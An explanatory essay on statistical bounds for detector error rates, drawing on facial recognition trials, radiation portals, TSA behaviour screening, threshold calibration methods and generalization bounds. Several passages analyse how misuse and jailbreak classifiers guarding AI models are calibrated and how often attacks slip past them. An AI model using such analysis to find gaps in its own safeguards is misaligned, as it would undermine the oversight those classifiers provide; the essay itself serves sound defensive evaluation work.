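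Putting the volunteers on the live watchlist would have disrupted the operation, so the testers saved the video and later replayed it against two lists of their own. One contained the volunteers and about 178,000 custody photographs, so any pass without a correct match was a miss. The other contained only the custody photographs, so any match for a volunteer was false. Each pass therefore served as both a positive and a negative trial. The testers disregarded all matches for passers-by because they could not tell which were correct, so the public made the scene realistic but added no trials.

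| Match threshold | Miss rate | 95% upper bound | False matches in about 4,000 passes | 95% upper bound on false-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 21% | 22.1% | 0 | 0.075% |
| 0.62 | 18% | 19.0% | 2 | 0.16% |
| 0.60 | 15% | 16.0% | 10 | 0.42% |
| 0.60, revised settings | 11% | 11.8% | 12 | 0.49% |
| 0.58 | 12% | 12.9% | about 19 | 0.70% |
| 0.56 | 6% | 6.7% | about 46 | 1.5% |

The bounds are approximate because Mansfield rounds the miss rates and the number of passes. They also treat every pass as independent, which is optimistic because each volunteer made about ten. Both false matches at 0.62 came from one person, and the 12 at the revised settings came from seven people. If false matches depended entirely on the person, the sample would be 405 people, and the bound at 0.64 would be 0.74% instead of 0.075%. Misses were less concentrated, but recognition rates still varied between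 people with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, which raises the miss-rate bound at the revised settings from 11.8% to nearly 13%.

The watchlist was deliberately about 20 times as long as any the police had used, because a normal list would have produced too few false matches to analyse. When false matches are rare, their number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so Mansfield divides the measured rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000. At 0.60 with the revised settings, the estimate is about 1 false match in 6,000 passes, with a scaled upper bound of 1 in 3,700. For the error-free run at 0.64, the scaled bound is about 1 in 24,000. Reaching that bound without scaling would have taken around 71,000 passes with no false matches. The smaller trial is enough only if the proportional rule holds.

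After the first replay, the testers relaxed the software's rules about which faces in the London footage were clear enough to compare. Recognition at 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%, and the report's summary uses the higher figure. That figure may be slightly too high, because the testers chose the settings and measured the result on the same recordings.

Live operations give a much larger sample for false alerts, since officers can check each alert as it happens. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 10 people falsely alerted among more than three million faces scanned in a year. The upper bound on the false-alert rate is about 1 in 177,000, far lower than 4,000 passes could establish. The deployments also led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 99% of alerts were right, compared with perhaps 9% in the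 New York subway. But nobody counted the wanted people who walked past without an alert, so the miss rate is unknown.

The same limitation was more severe in a British Transport Police pilot. It scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. These figures imply a good false-alert rate, below about 1 in 70,000, but the lack of correct alerts could mean either that the system can't recognise wanted people or that none were in the station.

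Small counts also make it hard to tell whether errors affect some groups more than others. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance was significant depends on the proportion of Black people in the crowd. If half the crowd was Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5.5% of the time, but if a quarter was, it would do so only 0.04% of the time. In Mansfield's trial, false matches at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58 fell disproportionately on Black volunteers. At 0.60 and above, he found no significant difference and judged the system equitable, but at most seven people were falsely matched at those thresholds, so the trial could have detected only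 a very large difference.

### Radiation portals and rehearsed materials

American ports and border crossings screen vehicles and cargo with portals that detect radiation. The older portals cannot tell harmless sources such as ceramic tile from highly enriched uranium, as explained in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), hoped to replace them with advanced spectroscopic portals, which also identify the material. It tested the new portals at the Nevada Test Site in February and March 2007.

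In a test like this, the staff know what is in every load, so they can bound both error rates. But a portal's performance depends on the material, the shielding around it and the other cargo, so each combination needs its own runs. If a portal identifies one shielded source in all of 10 runs, the upper bound on its miss rate for that source is still 26%. If it identifies the source in 5 of 10, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%, so a report that gives only "50%" leaves out a large uncertainty. GAO made a broadly similar complaint in the title of *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008), which says that the DHS report on a later phase of testing "does not fully disclose the limitations of the test results".

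Pooling the runs bounds only the average error rate across materials. Ten clean runs on each of ten materials make 100 clean runs, which give an upper bound of 3% on that average. But a portal that misses one of the materials 20% of the time still has an 11% chance of completing its ten runs on that material without an error. A smuggler who learns of the weakness will favour that material.

GAO's more basic objection to the Nevada tests was that their methods were biased. Before the formal runs, the office running the tests carried out many preliminary runs with almost all of the same materials and combinations of materials, then let the manufacturers collect data from these runs and adjust their portals to identify those materials. GAO thought such favourable conditions were highly unlikely to arise at a real border. Additional formal runs would have narrowed the bound without removing the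 bias, because they would still have measured performance on materials the portals had been adjusted to identify. According to its testimony, GAO urged DHS to put off full-scale production until the remaining tests were complete, and to ask independent reviewers whether more were needed.

By 2009 DHS had improved its tests, according to the title of GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009), and the new portals looked worse than before. EHS Today's *New Report Finds Fault with Radiation Portal Monitors, Better Technology Needed* (2009) reports that they offered only a "limited improvement" in detection over the old ones. Biesecker reports that the office had not tested either kind of portal against heavier shielding because neither could detect threats at that level.

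That is a sensible reason not to pay for the runs, but the omission matters when someone quotes the overall miss rate. Suppose a portal misses 5% of sources within the tested range of shielding, and one smuggler in five uses heavier shielding. If the portal misses all of those more heavily shielded sources, it misses 24% of smuggled sources overall. The tests support the 5% figure, but 20 of the 24 percentage points come from a guess about how much shielding smugglers use.

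### Behaviour detection and random selection

Seeding was a poor option for testing SPOT, a programme in which officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) watched airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception. A tester can carry a gun through a scanner, but an actor cannot supply a genuine intention to attack an aircraft. The officers gave points for each sign and took a passenger aside for questions and a search if the total reached a threshold. If the points rose further, or the search turned up something like a forged document, they called the police. TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013).

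DHS, TSA's parent department, tried to validate SPOT by comparing it with random selection. Over 11 months at 43 airports, officers searched 23,265 passengers they had picked for their behaviour and 71,589 they were supposed to have picked at random. The study, published in 2011, counted a passenger as high-risk if the screening ended in an arrest or uncovered forged documents or seriously prohibited or illegal items. Behaviour-based selection was between 4 and 52 times as likely to find such a passenger, depending on the outcome counted.

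With either ratio, SPOT could still miss nearly all high-risk passengers. Its recall is the ratio multiplied by the share of all passengers whom officers refer. In 2011 and 2012, officers at 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals, while 1.3 billion people passed through the checkpoints of all 176 airports in the programme. If the 49 airports handled only a quarter of those people, officers referred about 1 in 5,300. SPOT would then have caught about 1% of high-risk passengers at the most favourable ratio of 52, and less than 0.1% at a ratio of 4. It would have missed many of the rest because officers had too little time to watch everyone.

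Random searches can in principle show how common high-risk passengers are, but attackers are too rare for this. Even if none of the 71,589 randomly chosen passengers was planning an attack, the upper bound on the share of attackers would be 1 in 24,000, which allows for 27,000 attackers among 650 million passengers a year. DHS therefore had to rely on more common outcomes such as forged documents and arrests. A 2008 study for the Department of Defense, which GAO cites, had already objected to treating success in finding drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success in finding terrorists.

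Even the more common outcomes may have been too rare to give a precise ratio. With three times as many random searches as behavioural ones, a ratio of 52 could come from 17 finds in the behaviour group and 1 in the random group, or from 170 and 10. The exact method for comparing two rates puts the 95% lower bound on the true ratio at about 10 in the first case and 30 in the second. GAO left the study's detailed findings out of its public report because the government considered them sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how precise the ratio of 52 is.

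GAO mainly criticised how the study collected its data. The two groups were spread differently over the year, with 61% of the random searches but only 33% of the behavioural ones falling between July and September. Officers also knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. Some airports excluded certain kinds of passenger from the random group. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind and chose the passenger in that place in the queue. The contractor running the study sent monitors to only 17 of the 43 airports, and to nine of those only in the last two months.

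The arrest figures had a flaw that would have favoured SPOT even if its officers had no skill. Passengers picked for their behaviour already had enough points to be stopped when the search began, whereas those picked at random had few or none. Officers called the police at the same total for both groups, so they called them far more often for the behaviour group. Suppose police checked 14% of the behaviour group and 1% of the random group for outstanding warrants. If warrants were equally common in both groups, SPOT would appear 14 times as good as random selection at finding them. The reasons for arrest fit this explanation. Every arrest in the random group involved forged documents or prohibited or illegal items, while most arrests in the behaviour group were for other reasons, such as warrants, public drunkenness or disorderly conduct.

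GAO also describes a smaller study of a similar programme in another country, which shows how a comparison with random passengers can mislead. Passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected ones to be sent for further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers instead compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes, and the researchers concluded that the first result was due more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

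DHS's science directorate defended the study, judging its limitations minimal and its results reliable, and the contractor pointed out that it had trained officers to search both groups in the same way. DHS also accused GAO of introducing errors by using different statistical techniques on the behavioural signs. GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's analysis, with essentially the same result, and then extended it to the full sample. The contractor had linked 14 of the 41 signs to at least one high-risk outcome, and GAO linked 18. This answers the statistical complaint, and GAO's result is somewhat more favourable to SPOT than the original. But GAO considered the underlying records too unreliable for either analysis to be conclusive, and no reanalysis could correct for the unequal exposure to the police.

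GAO's *Aviation Security* notes that TSA, when criticised for introducing SPOT before validating it, also said it had needed to respond to potential security threats. Urgency can justify starting a programme on thin evidence, but by 2013 SPOT had been running nationally for six years.

### Laboratory and field performance

The British police forces commissioned the street trial of facial recognition to learn how their software performed in operation. Tests by the US standards institute NIST had already shown that they were using a high-performing algorithm, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). Mansfield's study makes it possible to measure the gap between test and operational performance, because his team also took still photographs of the volunteers and searched for them among the same custody pictures.

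In about 4,000 searches with still photographs, the software ranked the right person first every time. These searches used no threshold, so they were easier than the street test. But excluding a pair of identical twins, no wrong match scored above 0.653 and only 13 correct matches scored below it, so a threshold at that level would have missed the right person in 0.3% of the searches. On the street, at the slightly more lenient threshold of 0.64, the same software missed the same group of people 21% of the time.

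Much of the difference came from conditions that are rare in a photography session. Photographers usually retook blurred pictures. On the street, people walked behind one another, and on the most crowded day the software recognised 77% of passes by volunteers shorter than 170 cm, compared with 91% for taller ones. In Cardiff, heat disabled the cameras, and staff installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. Recognition dropped until the testers changed the software's settings for that footage.

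The volunteers were still easier to recognise than many wanted people would be. Their watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old, and the testers had asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached. Video compression, however, may have made them harder to recognise. The bounds in the table allow only for chance in the sample of passes, with a margin of about one percentage point. Recognition at the revised settings ranged from 83% on one day to 94% on another, so the uncertainty for a police force planning its next deployment is much larger than that margin.

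The National Physical Laboratory (2026) later used the 2022 recordings for a laboratory test of another company's software, Corsight's Apollo 4. Testing different products on the same passes makes the comparison fair and avoids sending hundreds of volunteers back into the street. But it also repeats the conditions of the original five days, all of which were bright and sunny.

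## Training data, calibration data and the choice of threshold

The exact bounds apply to a detector fixed before the trials began. But developers also need labelled cases to train the detector, set its threshold and choose between versions, and when real positives are scarce it is tempting to use the same cases for all of these tasks and for the trials. The error count is then too low. GAO had this concern about the radiation portals that manufacturers had adjusted to the test materials.

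A classifier that stores 10,000 harmful prompts from its training and flags only exact copies of them makes no errors on those prompts. The rule of three would put its miss rate below 0.03%, but it misses every harmful prompt worded differently. Real classifiers do much better on new cases, but training still favours rules that fit the training cases, including those that fit by chance. A count of training errors therefore does not bound the true error rate. A valid bound needs either cases that played no part in the developers' choices or a correction for the range of options they chose from.

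### Setting a threshold on held-out cases

Developers can keep some labelled cases out of training as a calibration set and use them to choose the threshold. The obvious rule is to take the lowest threshold that flags no more than, say, 5% of the held-out negatives. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this rule on 1,000 simulated data sets. Each had about 500 negatives, with scores on a bell curve centred on 0, and about 500 positives, with scores on one centred on 2. Because they had chosen the curves, they could calculate the true false-positive rate at any threshold. At the threshold the rule chose, that rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets.

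This is to be expected, because an observed rate is about as likely to fall below the true rate as above it. Five-fold cross-validation did no better. It splits the negatives into five parts, measures the rate on each and averages the results, so it still sets the threshold where the estimated rate equals the target, with no margin for chance.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) calls tuning the threshold on validation data the standard approach for classifiers built on language models, and points out that it gives no guarantee for a finite sample. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on AI models whose threshold is the smallest one that keeps the observed alarm rates on validation data within two caps. The caps were set before the main evaluation, which is good practice, but capping the observed rates does not put a confidence bound on the true rates.

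Tong and his co-authors' umbrella algorithm adds the missing margin. It takes its name from its generality, since it works with any classifier that outputs a score. The developers choose α, the highest false-positive rate they will accept, and δ, the risk they will take that the true rate is higher. They train the classifier, score n held-out negatives and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th score in this order, and the classifier flags anything above it. The developers use the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, where

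v(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n−j), summed from j = k to j = n,

and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n.

When α is 5%, a threshold flags more than 5% of negatives if it is below the score that exactly 5% of all negatives exceed. The k-th held-out score can be below that score only if at least k of the n held-out negatives are. Each held-out negative has a 95% chance of scoring below it, so v(k) is the binomial probability that at least k of them do.

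With 59 held-out negatives and both α and δ at 5%, the only choice is k = 59, the highest score, which fails with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. With 58 negatives, even the highest score fails 5.1% of the time, so no threshold qualifies. With 1,000 negatives, the rule gives k = 962, which leaves 38 negatives above the threshold and has a 4.3% risk of failure. Leaving 39 above it would raise the risk to about 6%. The Clopper–Pearson calculation gives the same answer, since its upper bound on the error rate after 38 errors in 1,000 trials is just under 5%.

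The margin makes the detector miss some more positives. The table shows the rule applied to the bell curves from the simulation. A developer who knew those curves exactly could hold false positives at 5% while missing 36% of positives.

| Held-out negatives | Number the threshold may flag | Observed false-positive rate | Typical miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 61% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 55% |
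| 500 | 16 | 3.2% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% | 37% |

The rule searches as many possible thresholds as there are held-out negatives, but its error bound needs no extra allowance for the search. Raising a threshold can only remove false alarms, so the thresholds form a single ordered series, and the rule fails only if it chooses one that is too low. Unrelated classifiers have no such order, so choosing among them requires a substantial allowance.

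The algorithm also extends to more than two classes. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package for classes ranked by severity, sets thresholds one after another so that each limits the risk of placing a serious case in a milder class. All versions assume that the held-out cases of each class are independent draws from the same population as future cases of that class.

### Using positives as well as negatives

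The same rule can limit misses if developers hold out harmful cases and count up from the lowest score. To certify a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, they need at least 299 harmful cases, and the threshold can be no higher than the lowest score among them. To certify a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, they need at least 2,995 harmless cases, and the threshold can be no lower than the highest score among them.

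With these minimum numbers, one threshold can meet both targets only if every held-out harmful case scores above every harmless one. With 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless cases, a threshold can still meet both targets if it misses up to four harmful cases and flags up to four harmless ones. If no threshold meets both targets even with large samples, the classifier is not good enough, and the developers must retrain it or relax a target.

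Each claim has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 10%. For 95% confidence in both together, the developers can allow each a 2.5% risk, which raises the minimum numbers to 368 harmful and 3,688 harmless cases.

Cunningham and colleagues used both kinds of case to calibrate an earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's system. They set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. Matching the observed rate to 0.1% leaves no margin for sampling error, but a large sample needs little. With 100,000 harmless conversations, the umbrella rule would allow 83 flags instead of 100. The two-stage version and two others calibrated on WildChat later refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic,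 so the difference between WildChat and Anthropic's own users probably mattered more than sampling error.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction uses the same sorted scores but gives a weaker guarantee: a new negative has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, averaged over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. If no scores are tied, a threshold at the k-th of n scores has an average false-positive rate of (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), so the developers choose the smallest k for which this is at most α. More generally, *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) proves that the average error of split conformal prediction, which keeps calibration cases out of training, is at most α and at least α − 1/(n + 1).

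For 1,000 negatives and a 5% target, the conformal choice is k = 951, which leaves 49 negatives above the threshold instead of 38. If a thousand operators each calibrated on their own 1,000 negatives, their true false-positive rates would average just under 5%, but about 480 of the rates would exceed 5%. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the classifier for a year uses one of those thresholds all year, and its false-positive rate may be above 5%.

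*ConformalGuard* presents conformal calibration as the remedy for tuned thresholds that have no finite-sample guarantee. Conformal calibration does provide a guarantee, but only for the false-positive rate averaged over possible calibration sets. The false-positive rate of a single conformal threshold is nearly as likely to exceed the target as that of a tuned one. The excess is usually small when the calibration set contains many negatives. In the example, very few of the thousand operators would have a false-positive rate above 7%.

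There are usually too few positives to be confident that the true miss rate is close to the target. Conformal calibration can target a 1% miss rate with only 99 positives by setting the threshold at their lowest score. But the true miss rate will exceed 1% for about 37% of such calibration sets and 3% for about 5% of them.

| Target error rate | Fewest cases for 95% confidence (umbrella rule) | Fewest cases for the target on average (conformal rule) |
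|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

*CRC-Screen* (2026) applies the averaged guarantee to screening for hazardous sequences at companies that make DNA to order. It uses conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other measures of error, and calibrates the miss rate on hazardous sequences alone. It sets the highest threshold at which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target. With n = 299 hazards and a 1% target, this allows two misses, compared with none under the umbrella rule, and leaves a 42% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%. The guarantee also weakens when new hazards come from different biological families, as the paper states.

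*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee and calibrates the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm. The appropriate guarantee depends on who relies on the alarm. An insurer covering thousands of separately calibrated buildings may care about the average miss rate across them, but the owner of one building needs confidence in the threshold used there.

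### Bounds from the training cases themselves

Holding out cases leaves fewer for training the classifier. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, notes that for some learning problems, training on the withheld cases as well would have cut the true error rate from 50% to zero. Statisticians have therefore looked for bounds that use the same cases both to train the classifier and to assess it.

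The simplest one is the Occam's razor bound. Before seeing the data, the developers fix a code that could describe any classifier they might end up with as a string of bits. They then divide the permitted risk δ among all these classifiers, giving a classifier with an L-bit description a share of δ × 2^(−L). In a code where no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. A classifier with true error rate p has at most an e^(−np) chance of making no errors on n independent cases. Setting this equal to the classifier's share of the risk gives

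bound = (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

When L is zero, this is the rule of three. Each extra bit adds 0.69/n to the bound because it doubles the number of classifiers that training could have chosen.

A classifier that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, must detect all of about 70,000 training positives to support a 1% bound on its miss rate. If the positives were held out from training, 299 are enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation is needed for a linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers of a model. Such a probe has about 188,000 weights. Even if each weight took only one bit to describe, a 1% bound from training data would need about 13 million positives.

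The bound is more useful for simple rules. In Langford's example, a forecast that always predicts no rain is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those days are test cases, a 90% interval for its true error rate is 30–47%. If they are training cases, and the forecaster had given this rule a tenth of the total risk in advance, the interval widens only to 26–51%. Langford also compared the two approaches on public data sets using decision trees, which classify cases through a series of simple questions. On some of the smaller sets, a version of the Occam bound that used all the data for training was tighter than the bound from testing on a held-out 20%.

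Most classifiers have adjustable weights, not a fixed list of possible rules. Vapnik and Chervonenkis dealt with this by measuring how flexible a family of classifiers is. Its VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the family can split into positives and negatives in every possible way. For a weighted sum of ten inputs with an adjustable threshold, it is 11. One standard bound for a family with VC dimension d and no training errors is

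(2/n) × (d × log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

For the ten-input rule, a 1% bound requires about 32,000 training cases. The result holds for every population and every rule in the family, so it is usually very conservative. Tong and his co-authors observe that earlier methods that used VC theory to control false positives needed more data than many modern applications have.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the size of the family with a measure of how far training moved the classifier. The developers choose a prior distribution over classifiers before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution concentrated on those that fit well. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the prior. If a classifier drawn at random from the second distribution makes no training errors, its error rate is at most about

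(KL divergence + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

A classifier with billions of weights can therefore have a good bound if training barely changes the distribution. But the bound applies to a classifier that draws its weights at random, and most operators run a fixed one. The bound is also looser than the exact test bound, even when training leaves the distribution unchanged and the divergence is zero. In that case, with 299 error-free cases, the formula gives 2.2% and the exact test bound gives 1%.

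In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested whether PAC-Bayes could give tighter error bounds than a held-out test set when there is little data to spare for testing. They used artificial problems with 30 to 60 cases and optimised the prior, the learning method and the bound itself for those problems. The resulting PAC-Bayes bounds matched a common approximate test bound, but the exact binomial bound on held-out cases was still tighter. This is strong evidence against using PAC-Bayes to certify a detector from a few dozen positives.

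### Why these bounds are loose for neural networks

Statisticians call a bound vacuous if it is no better than guessing, and most bounds computed from training data are vacuous for large neural networks. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed several such bounds for a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 5.84% of new ones wrong, compared with 90% for random guessing.

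| Method | 99% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Size of the network's weights | 3.8 × 10^21 % |
| Dividing the inputs into regions | 91% |
| Similarity to a network rebuilt from a selected part of the data | 57% |
| Similarity to a compressed network | 35% |
| Similarity to a PAC-Bayes network | 28% |
| Similarity to a network trained on a random part of the data | 17% |

The last four rows use Bazinet and colleagues' method, which is to train a simpler stand-in network whose error rate has a good bound, then measure how often it and the original network disagree on unlabelled pictures. The original network's error rate is at most the stand-in's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The tightest bound, 17%, comes from the stand-in trained on a random part of the data, because the remaining pictures serve as an ordinary test set. An exact bound on the original network's error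 rate, calculated from the usual 10,000 test pictures, would be about 6.4%.

Unlabelled data is easy to collect, but it can't help much with rare positives. When two classifiers disagree on live traffic, the case is almost always harmless. If misuse makes up 0.001% of the traffic, they could agree on 99.999% of exchanges and still disagree on every case of misuse. To bound the difference in their miss rates, developers would need a sample of known positives, which they could use to test the classifiers directly.

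Other researchers have obtained tighter bounds by restricting the classifier. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a bound of 40.9% for the MobileViT network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures, but notes that such results usually require compressing the network or randomising its weights. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), earlier work on language models also used compression to get a meaningful bound, but compressed the models so heavily that they wrote poor text.

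Developers usually make a misuse classifier by adjusting an existing language model. One promising way to bound the classifier's error rate is to treat the existing model as given and describe only the adjustment. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this approach to language models trained on tasks with checkable answers, and finds that a tight bound requires reducing the adjustment to very few numbers.

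A classifier consisting of a written prompt to an unmodified model has an even shorter description. A 50-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 830 bits, so a 1% bound would require about 58,000 error-free positives. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors, which can shorten the description of likely prompts. Both approaches require that the original model was not trained on the positives.

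*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) reports tight bounds for DistilBERT, a small language model, using a method that trains on as few cases as possible. If those cases are enough to reproduce the classifier, the rest can be used much like test cases. The same method produced the 57% in the table, so how well it works seems to depend heavily on the problem.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

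Developers often train many classifiers and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on a shared test set. Suppose they test 100 classifiers on 100 positives, and each has a true miss rate of 4%. Each classifier has a 1.7% chance of catching all 100 positives. If their errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one does. The rule of three would then give that classifier an upper bound of 3%, which is below its true miss rate.

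A valid bound divides the 5% risk among the candidates. If the classifier chosen from 100 candidates made no errors, its bound is ln(100/0.05)/n, or about 7.6/n, instead of 3/n. In the example this gives 7.6%. A 1% bound requires 757 positives instead of 299. The multiplier rises slowly with the number of candidates, reaching only 16.8 for a million.

The correction must count every classifier the developers could have chosen, not only those they remember testing. If they look at the errors, fix the classifier and test it again on the same cases, they also have to count the fixes they would have made after seeing different errors. Langford proves that the correction cannot be made much smaller in general. But it is too cautious when the candidates are nearly identical, because they make the same errors and testing 100 of them is little different from testing one.

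Choosing a candidate on one set and testing it on another is simpler. Developers with 757 positives could use 458 to compare candidates and save 299 for a single test of the winner. If the winner makes no errors on those 299, the developers get the same 1% bound, however many candidates they compared.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores. For each pair, they chose the weight that minimised the attack success rate on the test set, which makes the reported rates slightly too low. The test set came from about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, all by people whose attacks they had kept out of training. That was a sound precaution, but it doesn't remove this bias.

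The bias is probably small. Neighbouring weights flag nearly the same exchanges, and for the pairs that included a linear probe, equal weights did almost as well as the best ones. Suppose a classifier let through 98 of 7,000 independent attacks, or 1.4%, which is about the success rate against Cunningham and colleagues' best single probe. The 95% upper bound would be 1.7%, and treating the classifier as the best of 100 would raise it only to 1.9%. Cunningham and colleagues also used these data to compare training methods and choices of layers, so they could have fitted those to the test set too. The new attacks that red-teamers later made on the production system are better evidence of its miss rate.

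### Synthetic training data and scarce positives

Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic data, which language models generate from a set of rules about harmful and harmless content. A developer can generate a million harmful examples this way, and a classifier that flags every one of a million fresh examples has a miss-rate bound of 0.0003%. That bound applies only to examples from that generator. If one real attack in ten is of a kind the generator never produces, and the classifier misses half of those, its miss rate on real attacks is at least 5%. Testing on held-out synthetic examples would not reveal this, because they come from the same generator. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and they also recommend regular human red-teaming.

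Synthetic labels have a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues trained one of their probes using a larger classifier's scores as labels. Such a probe can match the classifier almost perfectly and still miss whatever the classifier misses. If the classifier misses 4% of positives and the probe disagrees with it on another 1%, the probe may miss as many as 5%.

Synthetic data is still very useful for training, where its flaws make the classifier worse but do not invalidate the bound. The umbrella guarantee holds however the developers trained the classifier, provided that the held-out cases are real and were not used in training. A developer with 300 real positives and plenty of synthetic ones can therefore train on the synthetic ones and save all the real ones for calibration or testing. However, a classifier trained without real attacks may score some of them very low. The threshold must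 then also be low, which produces more false alarms.

Without good synthetic data, training and calibration have to draw on the same few cases. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer with 50 cases of the class whose errors matter most. To limit the error rate on that class to 5% with 90% confidence, the umbrella rule needs 45 of those cases for calibration, which leaves five for training.

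Wang and colleagues avoid the split by assuming that the measurements in both classes follow bell curves of the same shape. They can then train on all 50 cases and calculate the threshold from the curves. In simulations where the assumption was true, their method had an average critical error of 3.1% and an error rate of 45% on the other class. The umbrella rule, with 90% of the critical cases held out, gave 2.2% and 61%. Tong, Xia and colleagues (*Neyman-Pearson classification*, 2020) had earlier used a similar model to remove the minimum sample size requirement, though their method still splits the data.

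Wang and colleagues' method also controlled the critical error better than its competitors on spam email data that were clearly not normally distributed. This is encouraging for targets near 5%, but much less so for very low miss rates. A sample of 50 positives contains, on average, half a case from the lowest-scoring 1%. A threshold for a 1% miss rate would therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and attackers try to produce low-scoring cases, where the curve fits worst.

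Developers who don't trust such a model have to accept a looser target. Tong, Feng and Li applied their method to records from the Early Warning Project, which tries to predict mass killings by governments. Only 60 of the 6,365 records preceded a mass killing, and half of those were used for training, which left 30 for setting the threshold. They suggested 20% as a reasonable upper bound on the share of mass killings missed, at 90% confidence, if forecasters can accept false alarms on 40% of the other records. With 30 held-out cases, the lowest bound they could have supported at that confidence was 7.4%, which would have required a threshold low enough to catch all 30.

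## Measuring missed cases in live traffic

A detector in service processes far more cases than any test could supply, but nobody knows the true status of most of them. Reviewers may have time to label only a few thousand, and which error rates the operator can bound depends on which cases they choose.

### Reviewing only the flagged cases

It makes sense to start with flagged cases because harm is much more common among them. Suppose a misuse classifier flags 5,000 of 10 million exchanges, and reviewers find that 500 of the 5,000 are harmful. Its precision is 10%. The other 4,500 are false alarms among nearly 10 million harmless exchanges, so the false-positive rate is 0.045%. Even if the classifier had missed 10,000 harmful exchanges, this rate would barely change, because the number of harmless exchanges would be only 0.1% smaller.

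The operator could have known that the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05% without reviewing any exchanges, because the flag rate is a rough upper bound on it. The two rates are also close when positives are rare. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, correct flags add at most 0.001 percentage points to the flag rate, so a flag rate of 0.05% puts the false-positive rate between 0.049% and 0.05%. A production refusal rate like Anthropic's is therefore good evidence about false alarms.

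Recall is much harder to measure. If reviewers look only at flagged exchanges, they find only the harmful ones that the classifier caught, so any classifier appears to have a recall of 100%. This is an extreme case of partial verification bias. According to *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), the bias occurs when researchers check only some cases against the truth and choose them based on the test's result.

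Adding a few unflagged cases does not help if the analyst pools them with the rest. Suppose reviewers also check 3,000 random unflagged exchanges and find one harmful one. In the pooled data, the classifier caught 500 of 501 harmful exchanges, or 99.8%. But the reviewers checked every flagged exchange and only about 1 in 3,330 of the unflagged ones, so the one they found represents about 3,330 missed harmful exchanges. The estimated recall is then 500 out of about 3,830, or 13%. Pooling also inflates the false-positive rate from its true value of 0.045% to 60%, because 4,500 of the 7,499 harmless exchanges in the pool are flagged.

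*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) measures the same two distortions for algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a given condition. Ignoring the unequal chances of verification raised the estimated sensitivity by 13 percentage points and lowered the estimated specificity by 38. Sampling the algorithm's negatives at known rates and weighting them accordingly removed nearly all the bias. Sensitivity was still the least precise result, with 95% intervals about 23 points wide, compared with 0.3 points for specificity.

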